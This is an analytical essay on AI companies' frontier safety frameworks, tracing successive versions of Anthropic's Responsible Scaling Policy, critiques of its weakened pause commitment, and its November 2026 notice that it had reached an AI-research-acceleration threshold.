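A lab can change its safety framework much more easily than its share structure, and these frameworks tend to be vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, quoting the relevant passages and explaining each score.

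Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problems does not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

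Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not behaviour, and mainly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could be careful despite having a thin framework, or could copy a good framework and ignore it. The scores also take mature industries as the standard, which may be too demanding for a young one. But when a framework lets the company decide what counts as acceptable, outsiders can hardly ever prove that the company has broken it.

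Some frameworks now have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is small relative to Anthropic's sales, which reach about $1 million every seven minutes. The rule may also encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking the commitments they include.

### Anthropic's successive safety policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched safeguards to levels of capability. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures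 to keep the risk acceptable.

The promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. The table draws on their comparison and on Anthropic's (2026) version history.

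| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Implied promise to pause, with a narrow exception |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and public safety goals |
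| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level. Any company would find it hard to guard against insiders, and Anthropic called the revision minor. Still, the timing shows how a lab can meet its own standard partly by changing it.

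Version 3.0 went much further, separating what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

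The first case is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

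Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. Tests, especially in biology, were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had become less interested in regulation. According to the research organisation RAND, no company could reach the highest level of security alone. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also repeated its argument that less careful labs would take the lead if it alone stopped.

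Williams and Freund added that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to stop. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. They also liked the new risk reports, which cover some models the public cannot use. But Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added openness. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. OpenAI's promise of compute for its Superalignment team shows that such a commitment also needs a schedule and someone outside the team's management to enforce it.

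thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes a harsher view, that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead decide for itself whether a model's benefits exceed its risks. The change also damaged trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Many of these conversations took place because the commenter suspected the company of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance what AI can do.

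The critics are right that Anthropic gave up something valuable, even though the old promise had an exception. To use that exception, the company would have had to argue publicly that a competitor had forced it to lower its standards. Now it can go ahead without breaking its policy. But the revised policy gives the trust a new power, since the trust and the board must both approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

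Anthropic has nevertheless paused more often since dropping the promise. Its leaders chose to pause training in the summer of 2026 and chose the delay announced that November; the policy did not require either. Those choices are encouraging about the leaders, but give no assurance about what they or their successors will do next time. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, the board approves them, and the trust only has to be consulted.

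### The threshold notice of November 2026

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that sharply accelerates AI research. A model meets it if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of individual researchers, which could double without doubling the pace of progress.

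In an amended prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it might soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold but that no current model had crossed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. On 10 November, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, though METR compared it with a more recent period than the one in the policy.

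Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The policy calls on the company to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for problems, check Claude's behaviour systematically, and improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It also calls for risk reports on this work and a review by at least one independent expert organisation. Anthropic had already launched the security research in April. Anthropic also says in the policy that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety for AI this advanced.

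Under version 2.2, the same degree of acceleration would have required security that could resist state-backed theft, unless Anthropic used its exception. Twenty days after the notice, Amodei announced the delay to the next model's training, partly to protect that model's weights. Anthropic was working on one of the problems the old policy would have made it address, but it could set its own standard and decide how long to wait.

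The notice is some evidence that softer rules make a lab more honest. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold before any model had clearly crossed it, and might have been more reluctant to do so if the declaration had obliged it to stop. But Anthropic had also just become subject to securities law, which can make a company liable for misleading investors about a material risk, so the prospectus may have encouraged honesty as much as the revised policy did.

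Anthropic told investors it did not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering revising the policy again to keep people in control of that work.
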